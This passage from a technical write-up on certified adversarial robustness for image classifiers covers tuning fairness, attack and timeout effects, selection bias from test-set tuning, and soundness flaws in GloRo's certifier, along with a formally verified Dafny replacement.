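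If robustness causes most of the loss, the adversarially trained 1-Lipschitz network should also drop to about 77% clean accuracy. If certification causes most of it, that network should stay well above 77%, with similar accuracy under attack but small certificates. Adversarially training an ordinary network would show whether the 1-Lipschitz architecture makes robustness harder to learn.

If neither loss is necessary, it should be possible to enlarge the adversarially trained network's certificates without changing its predictions. Leino's theorem guarantees that some Lipschitz function achieves this, but not that a network of the same size can represent that function. A useful follow-up would be to train wider and wider 1-Lipschitz networks to copy the adversarially trained network's predictions with larger margins. If clean accuracy recovered as the networks grew, a lack of capacity would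 explain the loss.

### Tuning, attacks and time limits

A fair comparison should give each method the same number of tuning trials rather than the same settings, because the best settings differ between methods. In CTBENCH at 2/255, the best weight for $\ell_1$ regularisation, a penalty on large weights, was $2\times10^{-5}$ for PGD and $10^{-6}$ for IBP. Raising the IBP weight to only $5\times10^{-6}$ lowered clean and certified accuracy by about two points each.

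Certified accuracy also depends on the implementation. With the same settings on a five-layer network, IBP reached 92.88% certified accuracy in the CTBENCH library and 81.81% in an earlier implementation. When CC-Dist was retrained at 2/255 in the setup used by Melis and colleagues, it reached 59.80% certified accuracy, compared with the 64.60% that De Palma reported, while the retrained model's clean accuracy differed by only half a point. Melis and colleagues consider the teacher model the main remaining difference, and acknowledge that more tuning might narrow the gap.

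Mao and colleagues found that MTL-IBP usually had higher certified accuracy when trained with a one-step attack than with a stronger one, so training every method with the same attack could put it at a disadvantage. They tested the adversarially trained networks with AutoAttack and the certified ones with a combination of PGD and branch-and-bound. A fairer test would run both on every network and count a network as not robust on an image if either finds an adversarial example.

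Time limits affect certified networks less than one might expect. When Mao's group ran two strong verifiers on the same CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, both certified 6,436 images, and only 15 others were certified by just one. Adversarially trained networks may need a different setup. De Palma found that starting from looser but faster bounds worked better for his Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet64 teacher networks. Every experiment should report timeouts separately from images with a known adversarial example.

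Repeated tuning on the test set makes results look better than they are. De Palma tuned on the evaluation sets and notes that this is standard in earlier work on certified training, and Mao and colleagues report that published results are often the best of three runs. Picking the best of three runs that differ only by chance raises the score by about 0.85 standard deviations on average. With the variation found for IBP at 2/255, that is almost 0.6 points of certified accuracy, and picking the best of twenty would add about 1.3. For comparison, AD-CERT improved on the previous best ReLU networks by an average of 0.37 points on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. Selection on this scale could easily change the ranking of recent methods, but it can't explain a 20-point loss of clean accuracy.

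The remedy is to tune on 5,000 images held out from the training set, retrain on all 50,000, and use the test set only once. Retraining matters because robust networks benefit greatly from more data. At a gain of five points per doubling of the training set, leaving out a tenth of the images would lower certified accuracy by about 0.8 points.

### Unsound certifiers

A certifier is unsound if it sometimes certifies a prediction as robust when it isn't. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) describes three soundness flaws in the published code for GloRo.

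The most striking flaw was in how the code calculated Lipschitz constants. Tobler and colleagues trained an MNIST network without robustness training, then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. This barely changes what the network computes, but the code began to return a Lipschitz constant that was far too small. It reported 98.42% certified accuracy at an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues then found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images at that radius, so the true robust accuracy was at most about 13%.

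The code also certified an output at every radius when all its class scores were equal. An attacker who knows the weights can search for an input that produces equal scores. The third flaw was that rounding could turn the Lipschitz constant of a network with very small weights into zero.

To rule out such errors, Tobler and colleagues wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check a program against a mathematical specification. The certifier computes guaranteed upper bounds on the Lipschitz constants once, then checks each output against them. It uses exact fractions to avoid rounding errors of its own, but some rounding issues remain outside the certification function. It handles only fully connected ReLU networks, so it would suit small networks like the one proposed for exact training but not CNN7.

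False certificates would bias these experiments towards the view that robustness itself lowers accuracy. They make a certified network look more robust than it is, so its loss of clean accuracy seems to result from real robustness. Attacking every certified image is a simple safeguard. A single successful attack within the certified radius proves that the certifier is faulty or was misused, although finding none doesn't prove that the certificates are sound.
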